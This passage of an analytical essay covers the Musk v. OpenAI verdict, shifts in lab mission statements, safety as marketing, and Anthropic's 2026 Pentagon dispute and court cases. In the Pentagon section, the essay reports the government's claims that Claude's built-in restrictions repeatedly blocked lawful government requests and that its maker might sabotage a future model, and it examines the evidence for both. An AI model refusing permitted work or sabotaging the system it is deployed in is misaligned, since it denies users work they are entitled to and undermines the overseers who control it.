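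The jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They therefore did not decide:

- whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust;
- whether its terms required OpenAI to remain a nonprofit or to be open source;
- whether OpenAI, Altman or Brockman broke those terms or unjustly enriched themselves;
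- whether Microsoft knowingly helped them.

Both sides have claimed more than the jury found. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the jury had confirmed that the lawsuit was a hypocrite's attempt to sabotage a competitor. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves "by stealing a charity" and that the only question was when.

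### Why the date mattered

The time limit for filing these claims starts when the plaintiff discovers the wrong or should have discovered it. The American Bazaar gives the cut-off dates.

| Claim | Defendants | Time limit | Too late if Musk should have known before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | Three years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | Two years | 5 August 2022 |
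| Aiding and abetting | Microsoft | Three years | 14 November 2021 |

Musk had received many warnings by then. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of its public announcement in March 2019, and Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment that July. In September 2020, the month of his last payment, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

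Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion. Some of the record supports him. In 2019 OpenAI moved nearly all of the nonprofit's intellectual property, and all of its employees, into the new company. It also capped investors' returns at a level so high that they could receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit got anything further. According to FindLaw's text of the January ruling, there was no evidence that Altman had told Musk these details.

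The jury's finding still looks right. Musk did not need to know every detail to sue, and someone who publicly says that a company has captured a charity has good reason to investigate.

Musk's difficulty was partly due to the promise he alleged. If OpenAI had promised never to build a profit-making business, it visibly broke that promise in 2019. It may have broken a narrower promise, that such a business would never dominate the nonprofit, only later, but the founders' emails contain much less evidence of that one. A donor who sued in 2019 would have met the deadline, but the nonprofit was still in control then and Microsoft had only begun to invest. The change became obvious only after the deadline for challenging how it began had passed.

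Musk called the ruling "a free license to loot charities" for anyone who could keep the looting quiet for a few years. That is an exaggeration, because secrecy delays the start of the time limit for suing. But a charity that changes slowly and reveals only part of each step does have an advantage over its donors, who must decide whether to sue before they know how much it will change.

### Who else could sue

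Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's supreme court then allowed trustees and others with a "special interest" to sue as well, partly because attorneys general can't watch every charity. Courts still disagree about whether donors can sue to enforce the terms of their gifts. Gonzalez Rogers followed the more recent view that they can.

OpenAI objected that Musk had given much of the money through donor-advised funds, accounts whose managers legally own the money once a donor pays it in. The federal judge rejected this argument because it would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce. Her reasoning may help other donors, but it does not bind California's state courts.

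Other early donors would also have trouble with the deadline for suing. Even if the three-year period began with Microsoft's investment in January 2023, it ended in January 2026. A donor might argue that the October 2025 restructuring was a new breach, but would still have to prove that the gift came with terms forbidding it.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware are better placed to sue because they can enforce the nonprofit's stated purpose without proving that any donor attached conditions. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring such a case. But both officials have already accepted the restructuring on negotiated terms, so they seem unlikely to challenge it now unless OpenAI breaks those terms. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, take the case as evidence of how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's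 obligations.

### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk announced on 19 May that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, and called the verdict a "calendar technicality". The appeal will be difficult because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and the question of when Musk should have known is largely factual. If he wins, he would probably get a new trial, not a ruling that OpenAI broke its promises. As of early December 2026, no decision is publicly known, and it is unclear whether he has formally filed the appeal. xAI's appeal to the same court in July concerns a separate lawsuit over trade secrets.

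The rest of the original case is mostly about competition. Musk alleges that OpenAI and Microsoft formed a monopoly through their partnership and that OpenAI urged its investors not to fund rivals. After the verdict, Gonzalez Rogers said she was not sure these were good claims, because "there's lots of competition in that particular industry", according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk loses case against Sam Altman over OpenAI's overhaul*. Plenty of testimony at the trial had described that competition.

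In its counterclaims, OpenAI accuses Musk of trying to damage the company through press statements, legal claims and "a sham bid" for its assets, and Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss these allegations in August 2025, as The Star's *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025) reports.

On 1 July 2026 she appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims and all other claims without a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reports that Musk won an order that month that could lead the court to consider his antitrust claims. Neither those claims nor OpenAI's counterclaims would require a court to decide what the founders had promised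 their donors.

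## How stated values become a public identity and a selling point

OpenAI's nonprofit has to describe its mission every year in a public tax return. These descriptions carry some legal weight, because the tax authority can use them to judge whether the organisation still deserves its tax exemption. Willison (2026) compared the descriptions for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*.

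| Tax years | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity "as a whole", free of any need for financial return; help the world build safe AI; share plans openly |
| 2018–2019 | The promise to share plans openly disappears |
| 2020 | "As a whole" disappears |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself build "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and deploy safe AI responsibly, instead of helping the world to build it |
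| 2022–2023 | The AI should now benefit humanity "safely" |
| 2024 | One sentence: to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

The removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission attracted the most attention. In *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, Ebrahim, who studies how nonprofits are held to account, argues that the change shows OpenAI putting profit ahead of product safety. He expects it to be hard to hold OpenAI's two boards responsible for safety when neither the foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it.

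The deletion of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement is weaker evidence than it looks. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the word was in every earlier filing, but the texts she prints have it only in 2022 and 2023. Before that, OpenAI wrote of "safe AI technology". The new wording also predates the restructuring, since OpenAI's 2018 Charter described the mission in nearly the same words. The filing that dropped the word, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, still refers in its body to AI that "safely benefits humanity". Altman signed it in November 2025, a few weeks after the restructuring. Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that the words and the approach changed "to serve the same goal".

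Ebrahim's worry about accountability is more serious, because OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety. Still, a board could hardly argue that a dangerous model benefits all of humanity, and OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general explicitly mentions safety.

Two other deletions show more about how OpenAI changed. In its tax filing for 2018, the year it predicted in its Charter that it would publish less, OpenAI dropped the promise to share its plans openly. It kept the phrase about having no need for financial return until its filing for 2023, four years after Microsoft began investing. That phrase had long been a poor description of the business the nonprofit controlled, so removing it made the statement more accurate.

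Anthropic files no such returns, but its corporate charter has to name a public benefit. Willison (2026) found the wording in documents that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state of Delaware. In 2021 Anthropic's stated purpose was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced that ending with "for the long term benefit of humanity", and the clause in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is almost identical. The change fits the founders' worry about catastrophes, but neither version contains the word "safe". If the word's absence were proof of OpenAI's priorities, it would also be proof of Anthropic's.

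### Safety everywhere, ethics almost nowhere

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined far more of OpenAI's public language, covering 424 articles posted on the company's website between December 2015 and July 2025, along with 30 of its research publications that used "ethics" or a related word. A program counted 75 concepts year by year and grouped similar phrases into themes. The researchers then read the articles that mentioned ethics or that OpenAI had filed under safety.

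| Mentions in web articles | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety, safely | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles, or 3.8 percent, used "ethics" or a variant, and 11 of those used it only once. The article that used it most announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title included the word. OpenAI's researchers used it more often when they wrote for other academics, in 31 of 180 publications. Two of the three publications that used it most had co-authors from outside the company.

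Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI recast ethical questions in the technical vocabulary of safety and alignment, which gives engineers and compliance staff more authority than social scientists or the people AI affects. They also accuse OpenAI of ethics-washing, or using ethical language to improve its reputation without accepting any real constraint.

The numbers support the first conclusion better than the second. The study covers only what OpenAI wrote, so it can't show whether the company's conduct matched its language. OpenAI also used the word "ethics" just seven times in a year, and a company that wanted ethical cover would presumably have used it more often.

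The counts are also raw totals, so part of the rise after 2022 may only mean that OpenAI was publishing more. "Policy" appears 143 times in 2017 because researchers use it for the rule by which a program chooses its actions. The table shows no mentions of safety in 2015, although the launch statement that December included "safely". Without a second lab for comparison, nobody can tell whether OpenAI's vocabulary was unusual.

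But the study shows that safety became the main theme of OpenAI's public writing. The company used the word "safety" hundreds of times a year on its website shortly before it cut "safely" from its tax return, so one document is a poor guide to how it presents itself.

### Five audiences

The same stated value serves a different purpose for each audience. Recruits were the first audience. Musk wrote in 2015 that the whole point of OpenAI's launch announcement was to attract talent. A researcher who can earn a fortune at several labs may choose the one whose purpose seems most worthwhile, so a lab with a convincing purpose may not have to outbid the others.

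Business customers care about safety in a narrower sense. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei as saying, "Businesses value trust and reliability." Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written set of principles, a method it calls constitutional AI, and uses other models to catch users who try to trick Claude into breaking its rules. These methods came out of research on controlling AI, but they also make Claude less likely to reveal a company's secrets or abuse its customers. Businesses can want those protections even if they have no opinion about whether AI could cause human extinction.

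On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic presents its legal structure as consistent with its commitment to safety. Further in, it warns investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that a catastrophe might be more than any insurer, perhaps even the whole insurance industry, could cover. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. One risk Nolan highlights is the reputation of Amodei, who personifies the company's values and so could also damage them.

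Readers disagree about how frank the prospectus is. Nolan calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and what it would sacrifice for safety, because it wants to claim a grand mission and still sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. That complaint applies partly to any prospectus, since prospectuses exist to protect people who buy shares.

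A reputation for safety can help or hurt a lab with regulators, depending on who is in office. When California's attorney general approved OpenAI's restructuring, he predicted that "safety will be prioritized", so OpenAI's promises helped it get a structure that investors wanted. Anthropic endorsed a California law that makes developers of powerful models disclose how they try to prevent catastrophes, which displeased the Trump administration, an opponent of state AI regulation. Amodei was absent from a White House dinner for technology leaders in September 2025, and a dispute over military use of Claude later led Trump to order federal agencies to stop using it.

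The public hears the simplest version, usually as a contrast between two companies.

### The race to the top and the "healthy alternative"

Anthropic describes its influence on rivals as a "race to the top". When recruits or customers reward one lab for adopting a careful practice, competitors copy it to avoid losing them, and the whole industry becomes more careful. In his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, Amodei gave the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Some researchers joined Anthropic because it took the subject seriously, and then other labs built interpretability teams. Amodei said that Anthropic lost an advantage as a result, but that this was good for everyone, and that Anthropic then had to find something new to do.

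The most cited success is the safety framework, a lab's published rules on the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's theory, but governments were also asking for such rules, and at a summit in Seoul that same month, 16 companies promised to publish them. Labs have since revised their frameworks, but not always to make them stricter. According to Kahn, Anthropic has also borrowed from a competitor, taking some of Claude's principles from rules that DeepMind had published for an earlier chatbot.

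A race to the top works best for practices that are visible and fairly cheap. Interpretability research, for example, attracts good scientists and may improve the product. But if a lab delays a strong model by six months, a rival that doesn't copy the delay can take its customers. Amodei's theory therefore gives little reason to expect labs to copy one another's most expensive precautions.

Anthropic has also pursued a less generous brand strategy, which its staff call the "healthy alternative", according to Hagey's report in To Vima. Amodei has compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. The comparison is awkward for Anthropic because it sells the same kind of product, and tobacco companies in the 1950s falsely marketed filtered cigarettes as a healthier choice.

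The two strategies also conflict. If the race to the top succeeds, rivals become as careful as Anthropic and customers have less reason to prefer Claude. Marketing Claude as a healthy alternative works best when people think competing products are bad for them. Anthropic can pursue both strategies for a while by staying more careful than its rivals, but its marketing staff then have a reason to stress those rivals' faults even after they have copied Anthropic.

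The contrast reached its largest audience at the Super Bowl in February 2026. OpenAI had announced that it would put advertisements in ChatGPT, and Anthropic responded with four commercials in which chatbots broke off personal advice to promote a product. The commercials used the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude" and did not name OpenAI.

*Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* (Harvey, 2026) reports that Altman called Anthropic's commercials "clearly dishonest" and said OpenAI would never run ads in the way they showed. OpenAI had promised to label ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. Altman also defended advertising as a way to serve people who can't afford a subscription, and said that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people. The marketing professor Scott Galloway thought the reply was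 a mistake, because a market leader shouldn't acknowledge a smaller competitor.

Altman was right about the format, since the commercials showed something OpenAI had said it wouldn't do. Anthropic's better argument was about incentives. Two months earlier, Amodei had told Kahn that companies that depend on consumers' attention have a reason to make their products addictive. He added that he didn't object to such products in principle but wasn't sure the companies had the right incentives. That is a reasonable worry about where advertising might lead, but it is much milder than the commercials and has little to do with the catastrophes that worried Anthropic's founders when they left OpenAI.

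### Does a reputation for safety win business?

Anthropic has certainly won a lot of business. How much depends on what one counts.

| Source and date | What it measures | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, 2026 | Share of what businesses spend on direct access to models | 55% | 31% |
| Ramp, October 2026 | Share of American businesses on its platform that pay the lab | 44.8% | 40.6% |
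| VB Pulse, August 2026 | Share of companies naming it as their main platform for AI agents | 11% | 33% |

The first row comes from *2026* (Menlo Ventures, 2026). Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, and OpenAI has disputed its earlier figures. The second row comes from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), which uses data on payments companies make through Ramp, a provider of corporate cards and bill payment. The third comes from a survey reported in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026). In that survey, 162 companies named a main platform, and only 18 of them chose Anthropic's.

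None of these figures shows why customers chose a lab. The strongest testimony that safety attracted them comes from Salesforce's head of technology partnerships, who told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed the company towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. Independent safety tests supported their view. But resistance to manipulation is a product feature, and these customers might have bought it just as readily from a lab with no stated mission.

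Other customers talked about performance. The design company Figma was impressed by Claude's code, so it chose Claude for a tool that turns written instructions into working apps, but it kept OpenAI's and Google's models for other features. Microsoft, despite its stake in OpenAI, switched to Claude for some spreadsheet and presentation work because Claude was better at it. Kahn thinks Claude wins business customers largely by outperforming rivals at the tasks those customers care about, above all coding.

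Coding also accounts for much of the spending on AI. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spend $34 billion on AI coding tools, out of $77.3 billion on all AI applications, and says that in this market "money follows capability". In Ramp's data, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the October spending that could be assigned to a department. A lab with the best coding model would be doing well in 2026 regardless of its founders' beliefs.

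The summer of 2026 helps separate reputation from quality, because Anthropic's reputation for caution stayed much the same while its models disappointed some users and OpenAI's improved. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum*, reports that OpenAI gained ground in business spending and that Anthropic's flagship model sold less well than expected. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45 percent in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz considers that weak by its standards and blames mainly the quality of its models. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) concludes from Ramp's figures that businesses switch easily, depending on performance, price and limits on the use of their data.

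SpaceXAI grew rapidly despite a poor safety record. Its chatbot Grok had already caused several scandals when the share of Ramp's businesses paying the company rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in October 2026, the largest gain of any lab. Kharazian credits SpaceXAI's coding product and a popular agent. The share is still small, and cautious companies may be among those staying away.

A reputation for safety could also win business indirectly, by attracting people who can build a better model. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse. These figures suggest that Anthropic was an attractive employer, but not that its values were the reason. Staff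 also had a good financial reason to stay, because Anthropic's shares were rising fast, and DeepMind retained almost as high a percentage of its recruits without marketing itself as the safer alternative.

Safety probably helps Anthropic most with banks, hospitals and other customers that have a lot to lose from a misbehaving model. Other customers seem to care much less about safety than about whether the code works.

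### What a kept promise reveals

Any lab can say that it cares about safety, so saying it is weak evidence. Sacrificing something for safety is stronger evidence, because an insincere company would refuse to do so.

Suppose a lab has promised not to sell its models for some dangerous purpose, and keeping the promise means giving up business worth 14 units. An insincere lab cares only about the money, so it loses the full 14. A sincere lab also values preventing the harm at 8, so its net loss is only 6. Both labs would gain the same amount of trust from recruits, customers and regulators by keeping the promise.

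| Value of the trust | Sincere lab's net gain | Insincere lab's net gain | Who keeps the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 14 = −4 | Only the sincere lab |
| 20 | 20 − 6 = 14 | 20 − 14 = 6 | Both |

When trust is worth 10, an outsider who sees a lab keep the promise can infer that the lab is sincere. When trust is worth 20, the outsider learns nothing, because an insincere lab would keep the promise too. Keeping the promise distinguishes sincere labs from insincere ones only when trust is worth between 6 and 14. Below 6, even a sincere lab breaks the promise.

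A safety reputation can therefore become less informative as it becomes more valuable. If banks begin paying extra for a trustworthy lab, cynical labs will start behaving in trustworthy ways. The public may not mind, since neither kind of lab makes the dangerous sale. But outsiders then know less about what a lab will do when keeping a promise means giving up more business. If the forgone business rises from 14 to 28 while the value of trust stays at 20, the cynical lab abandons the promise.

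Changing a mission statement is easy, so its wording is weak evidence of a lab's sincerity either way. Anthropic's promise to keep advertisements out of Claude is only slightly stronger evidence, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. OpenAI had 800 million weekly users by late 2025, most of whom paid nothing, so the same promise would cost it far more revenue even if the two companies were equally sincere. Using a promise as evidence requires knowing what the lab gave up to keep it.

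### Safety-washing and the marketing of doom

Safety-washing means using the language of safety to improve one's reputation without acting accordingly. Critics who accuse Anthropic of this usually begin with its pace. *Anthropic Is at War With Itself* (Wong, 2026) describes a company that warns loudly about AI's dangers but "can't quite bring itself to slow down".

Anthropic answers with Amodei's original case for the company, that powerful AI is coming anyway and careful people should be at the frontier. If he is right, building AI quickly is consistent with fearing it. But this argument would justify almost any speed, so we can't tell from a lab's pace whether it is sincere. A charge of insincerity is easier to judge when it concerns a specific promise, such as a test the lab said it would run or a customer it said it would refuse. OpenAI should likewise be judged by the models it has delayed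 or released rather than by how often it uses the word "safe".

A related accusation is that the warnings themselves are advertising. Saying that a product could end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may impress investors and customers. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a more political version of the charge in 2025. After Anthropic's Jack Clark compared AI models to mysterious and sometimes frightening creatures, Sacks accused the company of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was scaring the public into supporting rules that Anthropic was best placed to follow.

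The founders' history counts against the idea that they invented the danger to sell something. Altman and Musk were exchanging worries about AI in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and Amodei was objecting to an arms race in 2017, when there was no product to promote. Many researchers with nothing to sell share the fear. Anthropic's prospectus also counts against the accusation. Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 percent, and if Anthropic thought such numbers attracted investors, it would have had reason to feature them there. Mowshowitz instead reads the prospectus as playing the danger down.

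Sacks had a point about incentives, since a lab that already publishes its safety practices would find a disclosure law easier to obey. But the California law's main duties fall on the largest developers, so it does little to keep small competitors out. By supporting the law, Anthropic also lost goodwill in Washington, where it wanted contracts and influence.

Anthropic's founders believe that AI is about to become immensely powerful. This belief makes them anxious, but it also gives investors a strong reason to buy shares in the company. The founders therefore have little commercial reason to question it, and even a sincere founder could overstate both the danger and the promise of AI without noticing.

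## Stated values tested by refusing business

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic had about 50 employees and a working chatbot, Claude. It could have released Claude months before ChatGPT appeared, but kept it private. Anthropic has since turned down a military contract and refused to join an industry campaign, again citing its principles. Whether any of these refusals is a costly signal depends on what the company expected to lose at the time, which may differ greatly from what it actually lost.

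### Keeping Claude private in 2022

In *Anthropic*, the journalist Rajiv Singh describes a debate on the company's Slack about whether to release Claude. Some employees feared that if Claude succeeded, other labs would rush out their own chatbots with less testing. Amodei shared this fear enough to delay the release. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic formally introduced Claude the following March, after Notion, Quora, DuckDuckGo and other partners had tested it for months.

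Anthropic's own account is similar. In March 2023 it wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had prioritized using it for safety research. About two years after the decision, Amodei told Time, "I suspect it was the right thing to do." These statements all came after ChatGPT had made the delay look expensive, and the internal messages from 2022 don't appear to be public.

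By delaying, Anthropic probably lost its best chance to lead the consumer market, but nobody at the company could have known that in the summer of 2022. OpenAI itself presented ChatGPT as a research preview and did not expect so much demand. Anthropic also had the money to wait, because Sam Bankman-Fried had led a $580 million investment in the company in April. A lab of 50 people would have struggled to serve millions of users, so an early Claude might not have done as well as ChatGPT.

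Anthropic also had selfish reasons to wait, though there is no evidence that they decided the matter. Running a public chatbot is expensive, and an embarrassing failure would have hurt a young company that presented itself as the careful one.

The delay postponed the race by a few months at most. Anthropic then reached users mainly through other companies' products, which helped it become a supplier to businesses, so it is unclear whether the delay hurt its business in the long term.

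The founders' sincerity is easier to believe because hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of Claude, so keeping it private could not have done much for Anthropic's reputation at the time. Anthropic also released the model once ChatGPT had started the race it feared, which fits its stated reason for holding Claude back. The episode is good evidence that the founders worried about a race, but it shows little about what they would do if they knew they were giving up a fortune.

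### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 is a better test, because the government told the company beforehand how it would punish a refusal. Many of the facts are undisputed and appear in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a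 target and launch a strike by itself.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing them.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It objected to autonomous weapons mainly because Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how terrible a mistake could be. That objection might disappear as models improve, but the one to surveillance was more lasting. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough.

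Anthropic was not refusing to take part in war. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Sharon Goldman, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report that American forces used a system containing Claude to help identify and prioritise targets in Iran.

### The ultimatum

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, marking it as a danger to national security, and cut it off from the government and the military's partners. Alternatively, he might treat Anthropic as essential to national security and use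 the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others that relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. His formal letter the following week was much narrower and excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems.

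According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, no administration had ever used the supply chain label this way against an American company. Congress had created it mainly to target foreign spies and saboteurs.

### OpenAI's agreement and the "safety theater" memo

Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The Intercept (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the agreement included two of OpenAI's most important principles, a ban on domestic mass surveillance and "human responsibility for the use of force". He added that the Pentagon already reflected both principles in law and policy.

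OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, published the next day, listed three red lines. The Pentagon could not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

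Perhaps the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI what it had just punished Anthropic for demanding because OpenAI's limits largely restated existing law and so were compatible with "all lawful uses". Anthropic had rejected that approach to surveillance because it thought the law was out of date. Altman's phrase about weapons is also weaker than a ban, since a human can be responsible for a weapon that chooses its own targets. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* calls OpenAI's claim about surveillance "misleading at best", and The Intercept complained that the company offered no proof. OpenAI announced amended wording on 2 March, three days after the deal, which suggests that the first version left room for doubt.

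Amodei attacked the deal in a memo to his staff on 27 February, which The Information published on 4 March. He called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater", and described much of their messaging as "straight up lies". He also wrote that the administration disfavoured Anthropic because the company had supported AI regulation and had not supported Trump. He may have been drawing a contrast with Brockman, whose $25 million donation to a pro-Trump political group he had called "evil", according to To Vima.

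OpenAI has a reasonable defence. It had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. It also told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the supply chain label, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. Anthropic's contractual limits had depended entirely on the Pentagon keeping its word, so a technical safeguard that worked could be stronger, though outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's does. Amodei was also not a neutral judge of the deal, which a rival had just won.

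OpenAI gained a contract and gave up nothing outsiders can see, so its red lines are weak evidence of sincerity. They aren't evidence of insincerity either. A test would come if the Pentagon asked for something OpenAI's terms forbid and OpenAI had to choose between the terms and the contract.

### The government's case

The government argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military fights. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes acting attorney general Todd Blanche as saying that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but they have no say over Anthropic's founders. Someone who fears autonomous weapons could still accept this argument.

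The government also had a practical worry. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and that its restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to a red line if officials called the company in real time, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, but such calls would be impractical during a battle.

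In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI should not reserve control over lawful military uses.

Lin found problems with the government's evidence. In the incident its lawyers cited most, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem when it learned of it. The argument about the overseas operation began when an Anthropic executive talking with a contractor questioned Claude's use, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Anthropic also could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon installed it. The government eventually shifted its case to the risk that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version.

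The government didn't act as if it feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The Information published Amodei's memo that same day, and no deal followed, though it is unclear whether the memo was the reason. By April officials were discussing how agencies could use Mythos, a new Anthropic model that was especially good at finding security flaws.

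The government therefore had good reasons to choose another supplier, but much weaker reasons to forbid every defence contractor from doing any business with Anthropic.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had designated it under two laws, as Parloff explains. Most of the dates below come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

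| Date in 2026 | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in California | Temporarily blocks Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the first designation |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Refuses to suspend the second designation |
| 27 August | District court in California | Rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Upholds the second designation by two votes to one |
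| 13 October | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found that Anthropic did not meet that definition. The law in the Washington case refers to "any person" and also covers someone who would "otherwise manipulate" a product, which makes it easier to apply to an American company with restrictions built into its model.

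The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin held that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She relied on Hegseth's complaints about the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and on the memorandum in which Michael wrote that Anthropic's hostility in the press had increased the risk. The appeals court's majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. The majority concluded that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

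The second designation still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Anthropic argues that the ruling lets the government punish companies for refusing its demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the full court to take the case, but the court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude; Lin's ruling left it free to choose any supplier.

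### What the refusal cost

The contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size. Most of the danger came from the sanctions, which could have driven away contractors and other businesses that wanted to stay on good terms with the government.

| Item | Amount | Limits of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon agreement | At most about $100 million a year | A ceiling, not actual sales |
| Loss in 2026 if all the sanctions stood | "Multiple billions" of dollars | Anthropic's own estimate for the court |
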